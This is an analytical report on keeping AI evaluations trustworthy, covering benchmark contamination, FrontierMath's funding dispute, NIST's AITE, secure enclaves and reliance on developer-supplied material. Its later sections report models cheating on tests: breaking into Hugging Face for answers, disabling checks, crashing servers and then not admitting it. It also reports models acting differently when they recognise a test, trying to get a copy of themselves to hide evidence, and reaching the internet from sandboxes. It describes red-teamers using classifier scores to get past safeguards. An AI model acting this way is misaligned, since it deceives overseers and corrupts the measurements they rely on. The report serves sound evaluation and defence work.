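Suppose a model would get 50% of the questions right unaided, but it has learned the answers to 10% of them. It gets all of that tenth right and half of the rest, so it scores 10% + 45% = 55%. If p is the unaided score and c is the share of questions the model has learned, the score becomes

c + (1 − c)p

A model that has learned a fraction c of the test questions gains c(1 − p), where p is the score it would otherwise have had, so weaker models gain more. Learning a tenth of the questions raises a score of 20% to 28%, but a score of 80% only to 82%.

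A margin of error does not account for this, because the extra 5 points appear every time anyone runs the test. A longer test with the same share of learned questions only narrows the interval around the wrong score. In the earlier example of two models that answered the same 600 questions, a gap of 4 points, which is smaller than this error, was enough to call one of them probably better.

A developer has no reason to inflate its model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge, because a high score is bad news. The temptation is instead to train the model to refuse the specific requests in the test. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 20% of requests. If its developer teaches it to refuse half of the requests in the test, the measured rate will fall to 10%, but the model may be almost as unsafe as before when someone words a request differently.

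A developer can also raise a model's score without training on any of the questions, by running the test on dozens of experimental versions and keeping the ones that do best. The final score then partly reflects luck, because the versions it keeps may have done well partly by chance.

### FrontierMath

OpenAI had this kind of access to FrontierMath, the benchmark of advanced mathematics that UK AISI used in its experiment on token limits. Epoch AI, a research institute, announced the benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI presented its o3 model, which scored just over 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). Epoch published a new version of its paper the same day, which thanked OpenAI for its support.

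Few people had known of the connection. One of Epoch's contractors complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known either. The mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email, so most people assumed that no AI company could see the questions.

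Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied under the post that this had been a mistake. Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing who paid for the benchmark or that OpenAI could see much of it. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Readers urged him to get that in writing. One contributor doubted that a written promise would help much, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept it. Others objected that such a promise would still let OpenAI use the problems to compare experimental models.

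Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and solutions except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing; for those, it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also acknowledged that it had been allowed to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, so its silence was partly its own choice.

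OpenAI therefore announced o3's score before there was a finished hidden set to check it against. Epoch's lead mathematician said in January 2025 that he personally believed the score, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. OpenAI staff denied that the company had trained on the problems or used them to guide o3's development, and no public evidence contradicts them. In April, Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. OpenAI had probably tested a version that used more computing, so the difference between the scores is poor evidence of contamination. But the dispute shows how hard it is to clear a developer of suspicion afterwards, even if it has done nothing wrong.

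Epoch has since disclosed on the benchmark's page that OpenAI paid for it and has exclusive access to a subset. Epoch also added a set of exceptionally difficult problems called Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems used for testing, and Epoch kept both the problems and the solutions of the other 20 to itself. That is safer than withholding only the solutions, because a company that has the problems can pay mathematicians to solve them.

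In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. The benchmark now has 338 problems, of which twelve are public. Few people read hidden questions, which may help explain why so many errors lasted so long.

### Practice, joint and government-only sets

Microsoft and CAISI could divide their questions into three sets. Both teams would use a practice set, which they could publish, to adjust their prompts and find bugs. They would use a joint set to check that their workflows give the same score. CAISI would keep a third set to itself and use it sparingly to check whether scores on the joint set reflect a model's ability rather than earlier exposure to the questions.

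Dividing a fixed number of questions into separate sets makes the score on each set less precise. A score near 50% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points on 600 questions and about 3.5 on 200. Microsoft's staff also couldn't review the government-only questions, so CAISI would need other outside experts to catch the kind of mistakes that Epoch had to correct.

If CAISI sends the questions to a model on Microsoft's servers, Microsoft receives them and may keep them in its logs. Commenters on the FrontierMath post disagreed about how likely a company would be to search its logs for test questions. To keep each use from making the private set a little less private, CAISI could ask Microsoft to keep no record, which requires trust, or run the model on government computers, which would require Microsoft to hand over the weights.

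### Looking for a drop in score

If the joint and government-only sets are equally hard, a drop in score from one to the other may reveal contamination. The model in the example above scores 55% on the joint set. It has learned none of the government-only questions, so it scores 50% on those. Writing J for the joint score and G for the government-only score, the share of the joint set that it has learned is

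c = (J − G) / (1 − G)

which gives 0.05/0.50, or 10%. With a refusal test, the warning sign would be a rise in unsafe replies on the government-only set.

Making the sets equally hard is more difficult than the arithmetic. CAISI could write all the questions itself and give Microsoft a random half, so that the halves would differ only by chance. If Microsoft's engineers wrote part of the joint set, they might favour subjects that their model's training covers well, and the model could do better on that set without any leak. CAISI could also test models from companies that had seen neither half. If those models also scored 5 points lower on the private half, that half would simply be harder.

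Detecting a small leak takes many questions. With 200 questions in each half, the 95% interval around a 5-point drop extends almost 10 points either way. CAISI would need about 1,560 questions in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point drop. It could use fewer if it adjusted for how other models did on each question, which removes some of the chance variation.

FrontierMath's Tier 4 was far too small to reveal contamination this way. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 problems over two runs. If the problems OpenAI could see were no easier than the 20 that Epoch kept private, and the model had learned none of the ones OpenAI could see, Epoch should expect three or four of the eight to be private. But at most one of the eight would be private about 7% of the time by luck alone, so even that result would be weak evidence of contamination.

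### Marker strings, new questions and closed environments

Test makers can put a marker string, a long random series of characters, in every file that contains test questions. Developers can then discard any document containing that string before training. If testers give a model the start of the string and it produces the rest, that is strong evidence that the model was trained on a marked file. Microsoft's backdoor scanner also relies on models' tendency to memorise training data.

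Marker strings take almost no effort to add, but they work only if the developer filters its data. Someone who copies a question into a forum post may leave out the string, and a translation or photograph of the question won't contain it. The method protects well against accidents, but it won't stop a developer that wants to cheat, and might help it find the test data.

Another defence is to replace some questions regularly, so that a leak becomes less useful. This is expensive for hard subjects. A commenter on the FrontierMath post found job advertisements in which Epoch offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, and estimated that the whole benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. At those rates, writing 100 new questions would cost $30,000 to $100,000. The old questions that testers keep to compare scores from year to year have also had the most time to leak.

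Evaluators can also run the test in a closed environment, where neither the model nor its developer can send anything out. UK AISI's experience gives an idea of the work involved. After its agents acted against real people during a test, the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations in August 2026. Several teams, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, then tightened internet access, set up live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests. On 1 October, UK AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume.

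Closing the environment can also make a test less realistic. The institute had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, so an agent tested without that access may look less dangerous than it is. Closed environments can also fail. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had reached the internet from test environments belonging to outside firms and entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic blamed mistakes in setting up those environments. Such escapes were very rare in these runs, but a single one could be enough to expose a dataset.

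### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST has begun to build a permanent testing service that uses hidden data. It announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026 (NIST, 2026), and testing began in August. The Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs AITE, and NIST's description of it doesn't mention CAISI or Microsoft. AITE's designers had contamination in mind and divided the work among three parties.

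A data provider gives NIST an original dataset that others cannot access and a task to perform on it. A model provider submits a model, and NIST runs it on the data in an isolated environment and scores the result. The model provider doesn't see the questions, and the data provider learns how leading models perform without running the test itself. In *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST promises to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, which is non-secret material that the US government must safeguard.

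NIST publicly posts the score of every system submitted, with the name of the organisation that submitted it. That prevents a company from entering several models and mentioning only the best, though it may also put off companies that expect to do badly. The leaderboard will include measures of uncertainty, according to a road map that NIST (2026) published on 24 July.

The first three tests all give the model text and images and ask for a reply in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists them as follows:

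| Subject | Dataset | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of quantum dots | QDC Patches v1.0 | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Curation of human genome variants | Genome Variant Visualization v1.0 | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognition of public safety events | Gumby V1.0 | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons, and physicists still tune them largely by intuition and trial and error. The mean squared error is the average of the squared distances between the model's answers and the correct ones, so a few large errors can count for more than many small ones. Errors of 1 and 3 give a score of 5, while two errors of 2 give a score of 4, which is better.

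The genome test concerns variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from a standard reference. Biologists need carefully checked lists of variants to test sequencing equipment and clinical tools. The test measures how often the model is wrong.

The third test asks whether a model can spot an emergency in an image. A detection cost function gives separate weights to missed events and false alarms. In its usual form it is

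cost = (cost of a miss × share of images with an event × miss rate) + (cost of a false alarm × share without an event × false alarm rate)

Suppose 1% of images show an event, and the scoring gives a penalty of 10 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. A cautious model that misses 20% of events and raises false alarms on 5% of the other images has an average penalty of 0.070 per image. A model that misses half of the events but raises false alarms on only 1% of the other images averages 0.060, so it ranks first. If the penalty for a miss is 100 instead, the averages are 0.25 and 0.51, and the cautious model ranks first. Whoever sets the penalties can therefore decide the ranking, even if nobody has leaked any images.

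AITE started with results for one example model, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tests. For now, NIST warns against expecting a model's score to carry over to new data. None of the first tests concerns weapons or cyberattacks, so the program doesn't yet do what Microsoft and CAISI have in mind.

It also relies on the data provider, who still knows the questions. If Microsoft supplied a dataset and then submitted a model, the model could already have learned the questions. AILuminate's hidden prompts protect the test only as long as the people who hold them keep them secret. A developer that can submit many versions of a model may also learn something from the scores alone, so testers should limit the number of attempts.

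### When both sides have secrets

In AITE, NIST has to hold both the data and the model. That would not work for some tests, because a company may refuse to hand over the weights of its best model, and a government may be unable to show the company its questions. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to study this problem with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes free software for computing on other people's private data. They are working under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a US legal contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside party.

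According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), CAISI and OpenMined will look for ways to test AI systems when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. They will use PySyft, OpenMined's main program, and later software built on it. ExecutiveGov wrote that PySyft lets researchers analyse a sensitive dataset without seeing it or getting a copy.

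PySyft usually moves the researcher's program to the data. The data's owner keeps the real data on its own server and gives the researcher invented data in the same format. The researcher writes a program, tries it on the invented data and submits it. The owner reads the program, runs it on the real data if it looks safe, and returns only the result. This protects the data, but the owner can usually see everything in the program, including any model.

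Protecting both sides takes something more. NIST hasn't announced which method the partners will use, but one candidate is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A test in an enclave could work as follows:

1. Microsoft and CAISI agree on a test program, and both read its code.
2. The enclave loads the program and issues a signed report that identifies it exactly.
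3. Once both have checked the report, Microsoft sends the model and CAISI sends the questions and answer key, all in encrypted form. Only the program in the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The program runs the test, releases the score and erases the rest.

Cryptography offers an alternative that needs no special chip. Someone can hide the number 17 by splitting it into 917 and −900 and giving the two parts to different computers. If the first part is random, neither computer can work out the number from its own part. To add several hidden numbers, each computer adds up the parts it holds, and combining the two totals gives the right sum. Multiplication is harder because the computers have to exchange messages. A model such as MAI-Thinking-1, which uses 35 billion parameters at a time, needs roughly that many multiplications for each token, so the method is still far too slow for a large test.

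Even with an enclave, the partners would have to take some things on trust. They would rely on the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken into enclaves before. They would also have to understand the test program well enough to catch any hidden flaw that could leak the questions or the weights. CAISI would have to trust that the model Microsoft supplied is the one it will sell. A digital fingerprint can prove that two copies of a file are identical, but CAISI would also need to see the fingerprint of the product. Microsoft would have to trust that the secret questions are fair.

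A sealed test also hides the transcripts, which evaluators need to find broken tools and undeserved successes. The partners could put a second AI model in the enclave to read the transcripts and report how many looked suspicious, but they could not check its judgements by hand without exposing the transcripts.

### Cheating during the test

Even if nobody leaks a question, an AI agent can search for the answer during the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets, to get the answers.

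CAISI used an AI tool that reads transcripts to search the records of its own past tests for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman count it as cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator has built it. This applies whether or not the model broke a stated rule or understood that it was doing wrong, because the score is misleading either way.

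They divide the examples into two kinds. In "solution contamination", the model finds information that gives away the answer. Some models looked up published solutions to hacking exercises, while others, asked to fix a bug, found a later version of the software with the bug already fixed. In "grader gaming", the model exploits the automatic scorer. One example was switching off the checks that a program had to pass.

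The rates were mostly low. Models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of the records for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing, each kind of cheating accounted for 0.2% or less. But the rate was at least 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where models had to exploit a known flaw in a server. The models had instead crashed the server by overloading it, and the scorer counted that as a successful attack. This added almost as much to the results as learning a tenth of the questions did in the earlier example.

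Secrecy helps prevent solution contamination. According to NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?*, Scale AI found that models were looking up benchmark answers online, and their performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, where many of the benchmarks were stored. Secrecy doesn't prevent grader gaming, because a model can crash a server even if the task has never been published. Gaming also makes comparisons unfair, since a model that solves the task as intended scores lower than one that doesn't.

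UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) examined attempts to cheat as well as successes, and reported that every model it checked tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests. The study covered five models with 475 runs each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Asking the models afterwards was unreliable because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, though sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

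Evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. NIST cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, and the more capable models generally cheated more often. UK AISI found no clear trend and thinks a developer's training methods matter a lot. If UK AISI is right, developers can reduce cheating, but evaluators can't assume the next model will behave like the last.

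Hamin and Edelman recommend reading transcripts with the help of AI tools, closing loopholes in the tasks, and telling the model plainly what it may not do. They also want each benchmark to come with standard rules on tools and internet access, which would suit a joint dataset particularly well because Microsoft and CAISI could write the rules once and both apply them. UK AISI manually reads the transcripts for all its published capability results, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has affected them. This slows its work, and it expects cheating to become harder to detect as models improve.

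### Models that recognise a test

A model that has never seen a question may still recognise it as a test question, for example because the task is too tidy or the files were all created in the same minute. If the model then behaves differently from how it would in ordinary use, the result will be wrong even if the dataset has been kept secret.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) drew on tests of models before release. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A model can consider this without acting differently, so the figure doesn't measure how much the behaviour changed.

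Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during its own audits and, in 43% of transcripts, found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A government evaluator would need that information to correct the score.

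There is some evidence that models behave better when they know they are being watched. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

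OpenAI found the opposite on one of its own tests. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real work with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reported that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones.

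The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, probably because they mistook the genuine warnings for part of the trick. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* noted that the models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the scores could still help to rank them even though they gave the wrong failure rate.

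This also complicates the search for contamination. If the questions in the joint set look more like a test than those in the government-only set, a model may score differently on the two without having learned any of the answers. Drawing both sets at random from one pool reduces that risk.

More realistic tests are the obvious remedy. OpenAI has tried replaying real, anonymised conversations up to a point and having a new model write the next reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that this method, using about 1.3 million conversations, correctly predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 92% of the cases where its frequency changed significantly, compared with 54% for standard tests. When asked whether it was in a test, a model identified the standard tests as tests at least 98.9% of the time.

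Microsoft could help CAISI build tests like this, since it knows what its customers' real work looks like, but it would have to remove private details first. Tasks that involve tools are harder to replay because software has to imitate the tools' responses. OpenAI warns that models are getting better at spotting inconsistencies in those responses, and that an environment that convinced one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

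## When evaluators rely on what the developer supplies

Government evaluators can get many things only from the developer, including Microsoft's records of what its customers ask for. To test a closed model before release, CAISI needs the developer's permission to use it. It may also need a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, documents on how the safeguards work, and engineers who answer questions. The developer decides what to hand over, and any of it can be wrong or incomplete even if nobody means to deceive.

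| What the developer supplies | What could be wrong or missing | How the conclusion would change | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model version | It is an early, faulty or specially tuned version | The score describes a model that nobody will use | Repeating part of the test on the released product |
| A version with safeguards reduced | Some refusals remain, or removing them has damaged the model | The model looks less capable than it is | Counting refusals, and comparing both versions on harmless tasks |
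| Internal documents | They are selective, redacted or out of date | Testers overlook a weakness or accept a poor argument | Reading unredacted copies and interviewing the staff who did the work |
| Logs and reasoning traces | Some are missing, or the model has learned to hide its reasoning | Cheating or deliberate failure goes unnoticed | Planting known examples, and inspecting training records |
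| Its own test results | It chose flattering tests or generous settings | The model looks stronger or safer than it is | Rerunning a sample and adding private questions |
| Computing power | Limits on tokens or speed cut attempts short | A lack of budget looks like a lack of ability | Checking whether the score was still rising at the limit |
| Staff help | Advice steers testers towards problems the company already knows | Testers miss problems elsewhere | Having a second team work without the advice |

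In tests for dangerous capabilities, most of these faults make a model look safer than it is, so a reassuring result needs more checking than an alarming one. A developer's own results can be too high or too low, because a company wants high scores on programming tests and low scores on weapons tests.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic supplied in 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI and UK AISI. Both companies argued that testers find more weaknesses when they know how the defences work. That matters because testers usually have weeks, while attackers have no deadline.

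Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving testers models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to one defence after another. Anthropic also supplied the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and its detailed content rules to guide the testers' search for vulnerabilities.

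It even let them see the scores from its classifiers, the filters that judge whether a conversation is harmful. With these scores, a tester whose attack is refused can still see that the last change helped if, say, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.70.

Anthropic patched its filters against some of the disguises and false claims that the government teams had used to get past them. It also rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards because one attack had revealed a whole class of problems.

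OpenAI gave UK AISI similar help from May 2025, when the institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), this help included access to unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, model versions with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off parts of the safeguards so that testers could probe the rest.

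Switching off layers of defence saves testers time. Suppose a system has three layers, each of which independently stops 90% of attacks. Only one attack in 1,000 gets through all three, so testers would need about 1,000 attempts to see one failure, and they might not know why that attack had worked. If they can test each layer alone, they will see a failure about once in ten attempts. But real layers may share a weakness or fit together badly, so testers still have to attack the whole system. OpenAI found end-to-end testing especially useful because it exposed mistakes in how the company had configured its products.

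UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and the two teams met about once a week. Some reports led to changes in the product or in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and others led to further training of the classifiers.

CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought they were useless to attackers because of OpenAI's other protections. It later found a combination of techniques that worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. If the collaboration had ended after the first analysis, CAISI would have reported that the flaws were harmless.

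UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* agrees that the institute's evaluations benefited from in-depth access, including "non-public tooling and safeguard details". NIST also credited the work with concrete security improvements and referred readers to the two companies' posts for details. These accounts are good evidence that the weaknesses existed and the companies fixed them. They are weaker evidence of how much the extra access contributed, because they all come from participants and none compares testers who had the material with testers who didn't.

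Deep access also affects how to interpret a successful attack. OpenAI pointed out that UK AISI could use information that real attackers lack, and that OpenAI had turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Towards the end of testing, finding an attack that worked across the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker who tried it. Such a test shows where the defences are weak, but measuring how likely an outsider is to get through requires a separate test under ordinary conditions.

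### When the tested model is not the released one

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download, and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena. LMArena is a public leaderboard where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score put Meta in second place, but it came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and not released.

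Meta had disclosed this in its announcement, though not prominently. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to suit human preferences, and LMArena changed its own rules in response. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested on the leaderboard before the launch, which gave the company many chances to find one that scored well.

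LMArena could check the difference because Meta had published the weights. With a closed model, testers would have to repeat some of their questions through the public service after release. If the two versions gave different results on 16% of questions, as models A and B did in the earlier example, a rerun of 200 questions would measure the difference in their scores with a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. That would be enough to detect a large difference, but not a small one.

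An ordinary mistake can cause the same problem. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It received one checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the second was the final version. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected new results and sent OpenAI a draft report two days later. OpenAI disclosed the bug voluntarily, and METR might never have noticed it otherwise.

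### Conclusions that rest on the developer's word

METR first used what it calls an "assurance checklist" in its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. An AI review of the model's reasoning also helped METR decide that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. Lucas Sato of METR later wrote that the published report left out some details and the checklist's exact wording, though none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

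The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max followed the same approach and set out OpenAI's answers more fully. METR wrote that it had not verified them and had assumed they were true. Its conclusions drew on both its own evidence and OpenAI's statements:

| METR's conclusion | Its own evidence | What it took from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The model was not hiding its abilities | 81 transcripts with visible reasoning showed no sign of this | OpenAI had not suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to disguise misaligned reasoning |
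| The tests had not missed much of what the model could do | Other scaffolds seemed to do worse than METR's | OpenAI had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically |
| The model could not easily sabotage OpenAI's safety work | The model was unreliable on long tasks | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety work, and people oversaw its security-critical tasks |
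| Progress over the next six months would pose little risk | The trend in earlier models | Confidential information supported METR's forecast |

In the first row, the check itself depends on an assurance. METR used an AI monitor to search the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. In an earlier trial, the monitor caught 79% of artificial examples, so it could miss about one in five even when the model wrote down its intention. If OpenAI had trained the model to keep such thoughts out of its reasoning, there would have been no signs for the monitor to detect.

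METR's conclusion could probably have held even if one assurance had been false, because it had a wide safety margin. METR put the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, at 2 hours 42 minutes. Counting the model's cheating as success would have raised this only to about 3 hours 50 minutes. METR judged that the dangers it was studying would require a horizon of more than 20 hours.

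By June 2026 there was much less room for error. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. It estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It therefore depended more on OpenAI's evidence when its own measurement was least reliable. It based its conclusion that the model was not far beyond its rivals on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

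OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the incidents. But if a later model has fewer reported incidents, it may be better behaved or only better at avoiding detection. METR wrote that a traditional pre-release test cannot determine which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

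Documents are easier to assess because a reader can find a gap in an argument without being able to verify every fact in it. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, and judged that it generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) was more critical of an Anthropic report on how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, partly because it cited a survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

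METR had good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them. In its 2025 experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. Survey results can therefore mislead evaluators even when respondents answer honestly.

### UK AISI's loss of early access

A developer can also withhold the model itself. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the United States, and that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before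 its release.

The reason is less well established. Politico, citing anonymous sources, reported later in September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. An unnamed senior American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners.

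Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* added that a British official, also unnamed, had confirmed the report to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond. The press also linked the request to Anthropic's earlier decision on Mythos 5.1, but neither Anthropic's statement that only American organisations had the model nor de Zoete's letter gave a reason.

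In October, LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing The Telegraph, reported that the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In December, UK AISI provided better evidence that access had resumed when it published results from a version of Mythos 5.2 that it had tested before release.

UK AISI had kept good relations with both companies, so this episode shows that an evaluator may depend on the developer's government as well as on the developer. The same could happen with Microsoft, which is also American.

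Lost access is also easy to overlook, because when evaluators publish nothing, outsiders can't tell whether they found no problems or never saw the model. De Zoete's letter settled that question for Mythos 5.1. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* disclosed that any of the four companies in its 2026 pilot study could have withdrawn without the public knowing.

### Testing models without the developer's help

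Evaluators can rely much less on the developer if a model's weights are public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its reports on models since 2023. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with developers and three with no company involvement. Those three covered Chinese models with downloadable weights, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series.

CAISI has tested several such models, including earlier ones from DeepSeek in 2025. In 2026 it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, after its release in June, both on cloud servers under its own control. The scores below are percentages, and those for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 come from the DeepSeek evaluation:

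| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private) | Software | 44 | 42 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46 | not reported | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32 (estimate) | 39 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74 | 75 | 79 | 81 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74 | 75 | 72 | 79 |
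| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 99 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 98 | 94 | 99 |

CAISI built PortBench itself and has not published it. In each task, a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result. The ARC-AGI-2 questions belong to the ARC Prize Foundation, and a few outside parties may have seen them.

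DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro was 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on the first three benchmarks in the table. On the last six, it was ahead on four and never more than 5 points behind. Opus 4.6 scored 199 points higher on CAISI's combined scale, which means its odds of solving a given task were about three times those of V4 Pro.

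It is safer to conclude that DeepSeek reported tests on which its model looked good than that contamination produced this pattern. V4 Pro did relatively badly on both sets of non-public questions, which is consistent with contamination, but the gap was almost as wide on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which uses challenges from a public website. The mathematics tests are little help because all the models scored above 90%.

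CAISI could have made the opposite choice, especially since its task is to defend American industry. To guard against suspicion that it had, it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, which is evidence that V4 Pro's weaker results on other tests did not come from a faulty installation.

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's programming ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it well behind the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. CAISI judged the model's overall ability similar to GPT-5.2's, which was released six months earlier, but agreed with Z.ai that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest programming model with public weights.

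CAISI also tested the safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Z.ai had published no safeguard results to compare with these findings.

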